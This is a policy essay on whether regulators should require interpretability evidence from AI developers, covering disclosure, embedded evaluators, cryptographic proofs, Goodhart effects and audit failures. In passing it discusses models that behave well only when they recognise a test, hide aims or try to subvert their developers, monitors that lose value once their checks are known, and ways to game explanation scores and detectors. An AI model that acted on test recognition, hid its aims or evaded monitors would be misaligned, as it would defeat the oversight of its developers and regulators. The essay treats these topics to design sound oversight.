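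The CAC has tightened its control of AI since 2022, and the main known addition is the testing of chatbots' outputs. It apparently found questioning a model more useful than asking for a fuller account of how it works. This is weak evidence against requiring interpretability evidence, because the CAC was mainly worried about forbidden content, which officials can see in a chatbot's answers. A regulator worried that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test could not rely on test accounts in the same way.

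The confidential self-assessments might be much better than the public entries. Sheehan and Du thought they could be anything from cursory to comprehensive, and outsiders cannot check. The public entries consist largely of standard paragraphs, as one would expect when companies have little space to answer a broad question about mechanisms and officials check mainly for completeness. China has not tried asking narrower questions about a model's internals, so its experience cannot show how well such questions would work.

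These accounts also don't connect the registry with Chinese interpretability research. A company can describe an algorithm's principles from its design documents, so the filing duty alone gives it little reason to hire people to study a trained network. Better evidence of a link would be an interpretability method that a company's researchers had developed for a self-assessment, or a faster increase in interpretability papers in China than elsewhere after 2022. Such an increase would be hard to attribute to the registry, because ChatGPT appeared nine months after the first rules took effect and drew researchers everywhere to language models.

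## How could a regulator see and use the evidence without exposing secrets or dangerous knowledge?

China's internet regulator publishes only a small part of what companies tell it about their algorithms. A regulator that asked for interpretability evidence would also have to decide what to publish. Mistakes could do more harm, because a full account of a model's internals might help a competitor, a thief or someone trying to misuse the model.

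### What a disclosure could expose

Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These concerns apply to four kinds of information, and each needs a different kind of protection.

A report on a probe might reveal trade secrets, such as how many layers a model has or what data the developer trained it on. But developers replace their models so often that much of this information soon loses its value to competitors, and a regulator could publish it after a delay.

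Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Written reports don't need to include the weights, so the weights are mainly at risk when an outsider works with the model directly.

Some findings could help people weaken a model's safeguards. Orgad and colleagues describe how researchers can locate the parts of a model responsible for an unwanted behaviour and change them without retraining the whole model. Someone with the weights could use similar knowledge to bring out such behaviour instead. The public would bear most of the harm, so the developer should not decide alone whether such findings are safe to publish.

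A monitor loses some of its value when people know exactly what it checks for. Future models might also learn about the monitor from their training data, much as the model in Anthropic's hidden-objectives experiment learned about errors in reward models. A developer can usually publish how often its monitor misses faults and raises false alarms without explaining how the monitor works.

The regulator could require the developer to name the interest that each redaction protects. A single "confidential" label for everything withheld would let a developer cite public safety to hide an embarrassing analysis. Many useful facts would remain public, such as the number of texts examined, the snapshot used and the decisions that changed, because they seldom reveal trade secrets or dangerous knowledge.

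The regulator also has to decide how much access to give outsiders. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Channel | What the outsider can check | What could leak | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted public report | Whether the developer's account is consistent and has obvious gaps | Little, if the developer redacts carefully | The developer, for false or misleading statements |
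| Confidential filing | The full argument and the records behind it | Trade secrets and details of monitors | The developer for a false filing, and officials for an unauthorised disclosure |
| Supervised white-box access | Whether an analysis holds up when someone else repeats or varies it | Design details, and the reviewer's own test texts | The reviewer, under its contract |
| Embedded evaluator | How a model changed in training and how the company responded to findings | Most things an employee could leak | The evaluator for breaches of confidence, and the developer for the model's safety |
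| State evaluator | The same things, at several companies | Several companies' secrets at once | The government, as far as the law lets companies sue it |

### Redacted reports and confidential filings

California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes similar grounds for redaction and would require developers to note the nature of what they removed. It would not require them to justify each redaction or to keep the original for a set period.

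Anthropic's framework would require the independent evaluator's published review to address whether redactions were appropriate and material, which SB 53 does not require anyone to do. Anthropic also wants readers of the public version to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all the developer's information.

An evaluator could test a redaction by asking whether it would mislead readers about the risk. Suppose researchers find that a model becomes more deceptive when they suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Redacting that result would fail the test, because readers would probably underestimate the risk. Redacting only the layer and strength of the intervention would pass.

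Officials who receive the full filing can check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that drew on nonpublic evidence, so that readers would know which ones they had to take on trust. A government agency could do the same in its published decisions.

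An agency can lose confidential information through hacking, careless staff or public-records requests. Anthropic's framework would exempt incident reports from public-records laws, as state law already does, but does not propose the same exemption for other filings. A law that required confidential interpretability evidence would need to exempt it too, or a competitor might be able to get it through a records request. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, but prosecuting them would not undo the disclosure.

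### Letting outsiders examine the model

Even an unredacted filing can contain a flawed analysis that nobody could detect from the document alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than a filing. As Yoo (2026) summarises the argument in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies may miss information needed to test a developer's claims, which is a reason to provide controlled access to weights, internal activity or records of the model's development. Anthropic's hidden-objectives audit fits this argument, since the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data.

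Under supervised white-box access, a reviewer works on the developer's computers, where the weights remain, and takes away only the results. The reviewer could train a new probe, repeat an experiment with different texts, or run several defensible versions of a method to see whether the answer changes. But the developer's staff might see the reviewer's test texts and learn what the next review will look for, so the contract should stop the developer from keeping those texts or training on them.

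An outside evaluator who visits only once, shortly before release, may come too late. Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the incident in which AI agents breached the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may already be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, stands to gain work from a requirement for embedded evaluators, but its argument is strong in the case of interpretability. Anthropic's September 2026 white-box analysis used an early snapshot of the model, and an embedded evaluator could have asked the company to repeat it on the version it planned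 to release.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as outside teams who would be free to publish what they find and would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of the company's own risk staff.

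Six days later the company announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic (2026) says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. This arrangement gives Accenture a reason to be lenient if it wants its contract renewed, even if Anthropic never asks it to be.

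In October, six METR employees began work inside Anthropic. The company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR could therefore publish an alarming conclusion but have to leave out some of the evidence for it. That is much better than a veto, but readers would have to rely on METR's reputation.

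OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

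The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo Research can publish what it learned from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may tell readers so. This matters for interpretability because a researcher might mention a worrying experiment that nobody wrote up. The evaluator would then need enough access to repeat it.

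Goodfire, the interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its assessments will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but a regulator should not treat it as an independent audit. Mowshowitz also argues that the four agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

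OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
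- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Amodei is generous in writing that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Mascellino's account of the accord includes neither employee-like access nor any duty to look inside a model. In that account, the outside auditor reports to the company's board, with no mention of a report to the government or the public. The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

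Thieves can also target outside evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an API key for publicly available models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but the next attempt could come when its staff have access to an unreleased model. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to protect their access in proportion to its sensitivity, but it does not specify who would pay if someone stole a model's weights through an evaluator.

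### A state evaluator

Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency would ideally do the evaluator's work, at first alongside private evaluators and perhaps eventually in their place. A government evaluator would not rely on fees from developers. It could compare several companies' probes on the same planted flaws, and it might have classified information about threats that a private evaluator could not see. Some legislators want the government to be able to obtain a model's weights, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

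If a government held several companies' model weights in one place, it would become a major target for foreign spies. Its examiners could avoid this by working on each developer's premises. A government might also want to use knowledge of how to weaken safeguards for its own purposes, such as cyber operations. Developers would have less reason to withhold findings if the law allowed officials to use them only for safety reviews and required a record of everyone who saw them.

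### Could officials use what they received?

An official with full access may still not know what to do with the evidence. They could not tell from a finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact" whether to delay a release. Orgad and colleagues report that people outside the field rarely use interpretability methods because they require a deep understanding of models' internals and familiarity with specialised software. Even specialists struggle to make the results useful. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

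One solution is to organise the evidence around the developer's safety claims. Apollo Research (2026), in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify those claims. At OpenAI it will assess four of them:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
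- If they did, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An official could understand a verdict on each claim without knowing how a sparse autoencoder works, and could ask what evidence would have changed the verdict.

Agencies will be tempted to let AI models read the technical evidence and write the audit report. Yoo tested how this might go wrong, using 60 passages of AI law and policy from the AGORA archive. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and had to write a report on each passage that identified the important issues and cited its evidence. The auditor always received the passage and the same instructions, but Yoo varied the additional evidence across ten conditions, which produced 600 reports.

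Some of that evidence came from the text, such as sentences a simple program selected. Some came from inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, and included named features from sparse autoencoders. In the shuffled control, the auditor received internal evidence in the usual format but from a different passage, and Yoo did not tell it about the swap. The instructions allowed the auditor to cite a piece of evidence only when it directly supported a finding.

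Five human reviewers first wrote their own answers without seeing the reports, then scored 240 reports from the four main conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except the last.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text evidence | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
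| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The average misuse score was 5.00, the maximum, so the auditor misused the swapped evidence in all 60 reports. Yet 39 of the reports scored at least 4 for correctness, because the auditor could get most of the answer from the passage. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion was sensible would have approved those 39 reports. Only three of them warned that the evidence was weak.

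One passage, from China's rules on recommendation algorithms, requires regulators to keep information confidential and gives people a way to complain. When the auditor received internal evidence from the wrong passage, the report was partly correct but cited evidence about transparency from another case. Counting citations would not have exposed the problem, because the auditor cited an average of 9.7 pieces of evidence per report with the swapped evidence and 10.1 with the genuine evidence.

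The auditor's reports were most useful when it had both text and internal evidence, but this does not prove that the internal evidence helped. The auditor had about 23 pieces of evidence in that condition and only about three with text alone, so the amount may explain the difference. Both models were small, and a frontier model might notice that the evidence did not fit. Yoo did not test whether human officials would make the same mistake.

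The stakes would be higher in a safety audit. In Yoo's study the passage contained the right answer, so the auditor could be right despite bad evidence. If an official asked whether a model had a hidden aim, no passage would contain the answer, and irrelevant evidence could lead to a wrong conclusion that would be hard to detect. An agency could adopt the shuffled control as a routine check by occasionally giving its analysts, human or AI, evidence from the wrong model to see whether they objected.

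### Proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent

A developer might want to convince an outsider that its model contains no dangerous mechanism without showing them the model. Establishing that a mechanism is absent is hard even when the weights are public. With limited access, the outsider also cannot be sure that the developer examined the model it is selling or ran the analysis it described.

Cryptography can help with those two doubts. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a system that proves which model produced a response. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights that doesn't reveal them. It then attaches a proof, called a zkSNARK, to each response. The proof shows that the response came from the committed model, also without revealing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such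 proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

In principle, a developer could extend the method from responses to internal evidence. Suppose it publishes a commitment C to weights W, and the regulator then chooses n texts, x₁ to xₙ. The developer would prove this statement:

There are weights W that match C, and for every i from 1 to n, s(W, xᵢ) < t

Here s is a probe's score and t is the level that triggers an alarm. The regulator would learn that none of the texts triggered an alarm and nothing else about the weights. Because the developer committed to the model before seeing the texts, it could not switch to a better-behaved one afterward. If the developer also attached proofs to the responses from its public service, customers could check that they were using the same model. The developer could also commit to a secret probe and prove how well it detected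 flaws planted by the regulator, without revealing the probe's details.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, proving the results for 300 texts would cost about as much as 21,000 to 28,500 ordinary runs. If a fault were active in one text in 100,000, the regulator would need about 300,000 texts for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. Proving those results would cost as much as 21 million to 28.5 million ordinary runs, which would be expensive but probably affordable for a large developer.

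The main obstacle is therefore the limits of what a proof can show, rather than its cost. If the probe cannot recognise the dangerous mechanism, the proof only confirms that an inadequate probe found nothing. Testing every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 fragments. To cover every input, a developer would need a mathematical argument about the weights. That argument would require an exact definition of the mechanism to be ruled out, and nobody has one for a hidden aim.

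## Would companies improve the evidence instead of the model?

A cryptographic proof could show that a developer ran a particular probe on a particular model, but not why the developer chose that probe. If a release depends on the result, the developer benefits from a reassuring one whether or not the model is sound. It can get that result by fixing the model or by changing the evidence, which may be easier.

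### How a measure stops measuring

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people use it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now usually shortened to say that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen. A measure may be an imperfect guide from the start, as height is for choosing basketball players. It may be a good guide over the usual range of scores but a bad one at the extremes. It may track the goal only because the two share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may go with quality because informative answers are often longer. A system that rewards length then gets longer answers that are no better. Finally, someone may manipulate the measure on purpose, though a company could have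 the other three problems while acting in good faith.

How much harm this does depends on how wrong the measure can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measured score, G is the quality that the regulator cares about, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has a very weak effect. If huge discrepancies are common enough, the top scores go to the cases with the largest discrepancies, and among those cases a higher score tends to mean lower quality. For example, a model with a quality of 8 and a discrepancy of 1 scores 9, and ranks below a model with a quality of 3 and a discrepancy of 7, which scores 10. A regulator should therefore ask how far a company could push a score away from the true quality, as well as how often the score is slightly wrong.

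### Choosing the analysis, or the finding

Suppose an analyst can choose among twenty defensible settings for a probe, and each has a 10% chance of giving a reassuring result on a faulty model. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one reassures is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The analyst can then file only that result. Real settings overlap, which lowers the figure. If the twenty settings fall into five groups whose members always agree, the chance is 41%. Even an honest analyst can end up favoring one result, because people tend to look for mistakes in results they dislike and to stop looking when they get one they expected. Mahale's study of circuits shows how much results can differ between defensible settings, even when nobody is trying to get a particular result.

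Letting the analyst choose among settings after seeing the results removes most of the evidence's value. Suppose one model in ten is faulty, and each setting independently gives a reassuring result on 90% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones. If a single setting is fixed in advance, a reassuring result cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1.2%. If the analyst can try all twenty settings, nearly every sound model gets at least one reassuring result, but so do 88% of faulty ones, and the chance of a fault falls only to 8.9%.

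A company can get a similar effect by analysing many questions once and reporting only the answers it likes. If it runs probes for ten kinds of misconduct and two raise alarms, it can publish the other eight results without writing anything false. Readers who do not know that it ran ten cannot tell that two are missing. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) lists the selective disclosure of favourable statistics among the long-standing faults of online platforms' voluntary transparency reports.

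### Raising the score of an explanation

Some explanation methods mark the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's decision. Researchers grade them with two common scores. Comprehensiveness is the confidence a model loses when someone deletes the marked words. Sufficiency compares its confidence on the marked words alone with its confidence on the whole text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

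sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Here x is the text, e is the set of marked words, and f is the model's confidence in its original answer. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the marked words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how to raise both scores without changing the predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. A text with words cut out looks different from a normal one, so the researchers trained a classifier to spot the difference and wrapped it around the original model. When the classifier detected that the marked words were missing, the system reported zero confidence in the original answer. When it detected the marked words alone, the system reported full confidence. In the film example, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.7,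 the highest possible value.

The table shows comprehensiveness on a set of film reviews, where each method marked a tenth of the words.

| How the method chose words | Original score | Score with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, words marked at random scored higher than any real method had scored without it. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Sufficiency rose less, by an average of 0.05 on the reviews and 0.20 on the questions, because it started closer to its maximum. The wrapper did not affect prediction quality on either set, but lowered it by up to 1.5 points on two other data sets, probably because the classifier sometimes labeled normal texts as altered.

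The study tested small text classifiers and does not show that the same trick would work on a probe or a circuit in a frontier model. But researchers still use the same scores. Mahale's circuit study included comprehensiveness and sufficiency among its four metrics, and comprehensiveness was lenient, rejecting only 13 of 3,960 circuits. A company free to choose its metric could pick comprehensiveness and would not need a wrapper.

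A reviewer who saw only the scores would have no reason for suspicion, but one with access to the system could find the extra classifier, or notice that average confidence on reviews without the marked words had dropped from 77.7% to under 5%. A target is safe when the easiest way to reach it is to improve what it is meant to measure. Hsia and colleagues do not conclude that targets are always harmful, and point out that lowering the error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, took real advances in computer vision.

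Training a model against an internal detector can also spoil the detector, so that a clean reading no longer means the fault is gone.

### What exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars worked much like the wrapper. Their software recognised an official test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the cars ran their full emissions controls only during tests. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model year 2009 onwards.

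The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, and engineers at West Virginia University exposed this by accident. The council wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly, so it hired the engineers to test some sold in the United States. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the award was about $69,000. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. The two Volkswagens were under the emissions limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the road test was not impossibly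 hard.

Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. In January 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements. It had settled a case over similar devices in its 1973 models for $120,000, which evidently did not deter it from cheating again. The US state AI laws set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, which may not deter AI companies either.

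The engineers could measure the harm directly, in cars that anyone could buy, on roads that Volkswagen did not control. An AI regulator could not copy all of that, because no instrument measures a hidden aim and outsiders cannot buy the weights of a closed model. But the regulator could choose the test conditions by having an evaluator run the developer's own probe on conversations from real use that the developer had not selected. The evaluator could then compare the results with those the developer filed.

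### Auditors that the company chooses

Independent auditors might catch a company that made its evidence look better than it was. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has tried this on a large scale, by making the biggest online platforms and search engines hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and no auditor can serve one platform for more than ten years in a row, but the platform still picks and pays the auditor.

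Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The DSA's duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" is new and open-ended, as a duty to rule out hidden aims would be, and auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for it. FTI Consulting, which audited X, went further and gave negative opinions. X declined to follow its recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusions on the points under investigation. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture for embedded evaluation, also chooses its own evaluator.

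Some auditors also let the company set the standard. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the Commission was investigating them. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on what the law meant, so where the DSA used a vague word such as "promptly", EY used Meta's definition. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms. An AI evaluator could similarly accept a developer's definition of deception and then confirm that the developer had found none.

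Platforms may even have fared worse when their auditors were candid. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compared four of the first reports. YouTube's auditor wrote that it had validated how the platform tells minors from adults, gave no accuracy figures, and reached a positive conclusion. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not get enough evidence about changes to the recommendation system, and reached a negative conclusion. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but a rule on interpretability should avoid creating an incentive to be less candid, for example by treating a missing error rate as a worse fault than a high one.

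The audits had some value. Zornetta studied all 19 and found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures, although the auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* likewise reports negative conclusions in nearly all the audits. In many cases, an auditor could compare a published figure with the company's internal data. An auditor would have no such data for checking a claim that a model has no hidden aim.

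A harsh audit doesn't guarantee a change either. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in the 2026 round, for the second year running. Pornhub still refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten privacy and drive people to less safe sites.

### More material than anyone can read

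A company could also comply by sending everything it has. Scott and Jahangir call the DSA documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI tool to search them. The tool matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that describes a risk in different terms. Holznagel found the hundreds of pages of audit reports easier to get through than they looked because much of the text was repetitive.

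Companies do not always bury officials in technical detail. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government notices about AI. For their length, business comments contained less evidence than other groups' comments, the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were trying to overwhelm agencies with it. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. This is only weak reassurance about compliance filings, though. Companies write comments to persuade, but they may file a compliance report hoping that nobody studies it. A long report also takes time to read even if it contains little evidence.

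### What the remedies would buy

Fixing the analysis plan in advance deals most directly with the twenty settings. If the analyst must name one setting before seeing any result, the chance of wrongly reassuring the regulator drops from 88% to 10%. Mahale's study shows that this is practical for interpretability. He committed to his plan in advance, drafted an abstract for each possible outcome so that he could not present either as a surprise, and logged every deviation with its date. He fixed his thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper six days later, so the delay can be short, at least for a small model. He disclosed that he had tried the method on a few cases before committing to the plan, but a company could try it on hundreds without disclosing it. The plan would have to reach the regulator before the final version of the model existed, and the company would sometimes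 have to use a method that it had since learned was poor.

Reporting every run makes it harder to hide the bad ones. In the example, a reader would expect to see about two reassuring results and eighteen alarming ones. Reporting every run takes computing time and could worsen the problem of volume. If ten developers each released four models a year and analysed each in twenty ways, a regulator would receive 800 analyses. At ten pages each, that is 8,000 pages, but a table with one row per analysis would be manageable, with the full records available for spot checks. A company could still pad the table with near-copies of a favourable setting, so Mahale's protocol requires a citation for every option. Regulators would also need automatic logs, since otherwise a company could run its first attempts without reporting them.

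A regulator can test the whole procedure, including the analyst's honesty, by planting flaws in models. An analyst who reassures the regulator about 88% of faulty models would have about a 0.2% chance of flagging three out of three, so three hidden flaws would almost certainly be enough to catch them. Certifying a good detector takes far more altered models, possibly hundreds. The regulator would also need to mix in sound copies, or the analyst could pass by flagging everything. Investigators in existing exercises have found some planted flaws and missed others, which supports the basic idea, but those exercises tested skill and not resistance to cheating.

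Keeping the planted flaws secret may not be enough. Hsia and colleagues attacked a second type of score, which uses a separate model to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for instance by marking a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". They had no access to that model, but they knew how it was trained, so they trained four imitations of it. Explanations chosen by a majority vote of the imitations escaped detection once they were at least 50 word fragments long. A developer that knew how an agency made its planted flaws could similarly make its own and practise on them. The agency would have to keep changing its method, much as Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" or periodically refreshed driving tests after the Volkswagen affair. The EPA added screening for test-cheating software to its checks within days of accusing Volkswagen.

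Random assignment of evaluators would have stopped X from choosing FTI's replacement. The DSA audits are good evidence of the problem but cannot show how well random assignment works, because every platform chose its own auditor. Solarova and colleagues list rotating auditors, publicly funded auditors and deliberately adversarial audits among the options that policymakers have overlooked. The main drawback is that few organisations can examine a frontier model's internals, and a random draw might assign a developer an evaluator that has never seen its systems. Rotation would also discard what an evaluator had learned about a company. An agency could draw from a short list of qualified evaluators and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute, so that developers would no longer control their own evaluators' fees.

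Keeping some detectors out of training is sensible in principle, but an outsider would struggle to verify that a developer had done so without seeing the training records. It also has a drawback for safety, because a developer that reserves its best detector for the final examination can't use it to improve the model. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer train with any detectors it likes, provided the evaluator holds at least one that the developer has never used.

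I would start by requiring tests with hidden, planted flaws and a full table of runs. Both expose a company that tries different settings until it gets the result it wants, without requiring the regulator to know which setting is correct. Assigning evaluators is just as important if companies would otherwise choose who plants the flaws.

### Are behavioural tests harder to game?

Testing behaviour doesn't in itself prevent cheating, since Volkswagen cheated on a test of what its cars did. A developer can choose flattering prompts, rerun a test until the score improves, or train its model on similar questions. The arithmetic of the twenty settings applies to these tests too. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, models can also recognise a test without an engineer programming them to.

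A company would probably find internal evidence easier to manipulate than behavioral test results, because internal evidence involves more technical choices and fewer people can check it. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can try their own prompts and publish a bad result, as the engineers in West Virginia did with the cars they tested, but only people with white-box access can redo a probe. If the model itself is hiding something, internal evidence may be harder to manipulate. Neel Nanda's old argument that internal activity is harder to fake than an answer still has some force here, provided that nobody has trained the model against the detector.

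A company that wanted to mislead a regulator about both interpretability and behavioral evidence would have to keep the two consistent. If its probes showed no sign of deception but customers kept catching the model in lies, the regulator would know to reopen the filing. Customers can't provide that check before release or while only the company's staff are using the model, which is when a regulator would most need an evaluator that the company did not choose.

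## Would a requirement pull research towards understanding that matters for safety?

Supporters of a requirement hope it would lead companies to gain more safety-relevant understanding, meaning knowledge of a model's internals that would change a decision about whether or how to train, release or restrict it. For that to happen, the rule would have to make companies want evidence they would not otherwise have produced, and that demand would have to bring in staff and money. Companies would then direct the new work at whatever the rule measured, so that target would have to matter for safety. A company that can satisfy a regulator by polishing its evidence has little reason to pay for better research.

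### Where the chain can break

A weak disclosure rule might create almost no demand for interpretability research, because a company could comply by stating that it had done none. Even a strong rule might at first only reassign existing researchers. Wiblin reported in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, without any mandate. If the field had 500 researchers and ten developers each assigned ten of them to compliance, a fifth of the field would be preparing filings. Higher salaries would attract newcomers, but training them takes time.

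A requirement could also pull research towards satisfying auditors. An auditor can quickly confirm that a report contains a labelled diagram of a circuit, but needs much longer to find out whether the diagram helps predict the model's behaviour. Companies would then hire people to draw diagrams, much as Chinese companies answer their regulator's question about mechanisms with standard paragraphs.

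The share of new spending that reaches safety-relevant research shrinks at each step. Suppose a rule leads developers to spend an extra $200 million a year, and 60% of it pays for research rather than lawyers and report writers. If half of the research money goes into better methods, and a third of that into questions that could change a release decision, safety-relevant research gains $20 million a year.

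The most serious danger is that a rule fixes today's tools as the standard. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) points out that companies that must use a named technology have little incentive to improve on it. It also cites a warning that a performance standard can have the same effect if regulators base the required level on a prototype. For example, if regulators copied the required detection rate from the best current probe, only similar probes might be able to reach it.

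### Europe's "right to explanation"

The nearest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and began to apply in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law makes an exception, they can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the law's non-binding preamble.

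Research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, grew quickly in the same years. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) included only three papers from 2015, but the number grew steadily from 2016 and jumped in 2018. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and found that growth outside computer science spiked in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The law was adopted in 2016 and began to apply in 2018, but neither event coincides with the 2021 spike.

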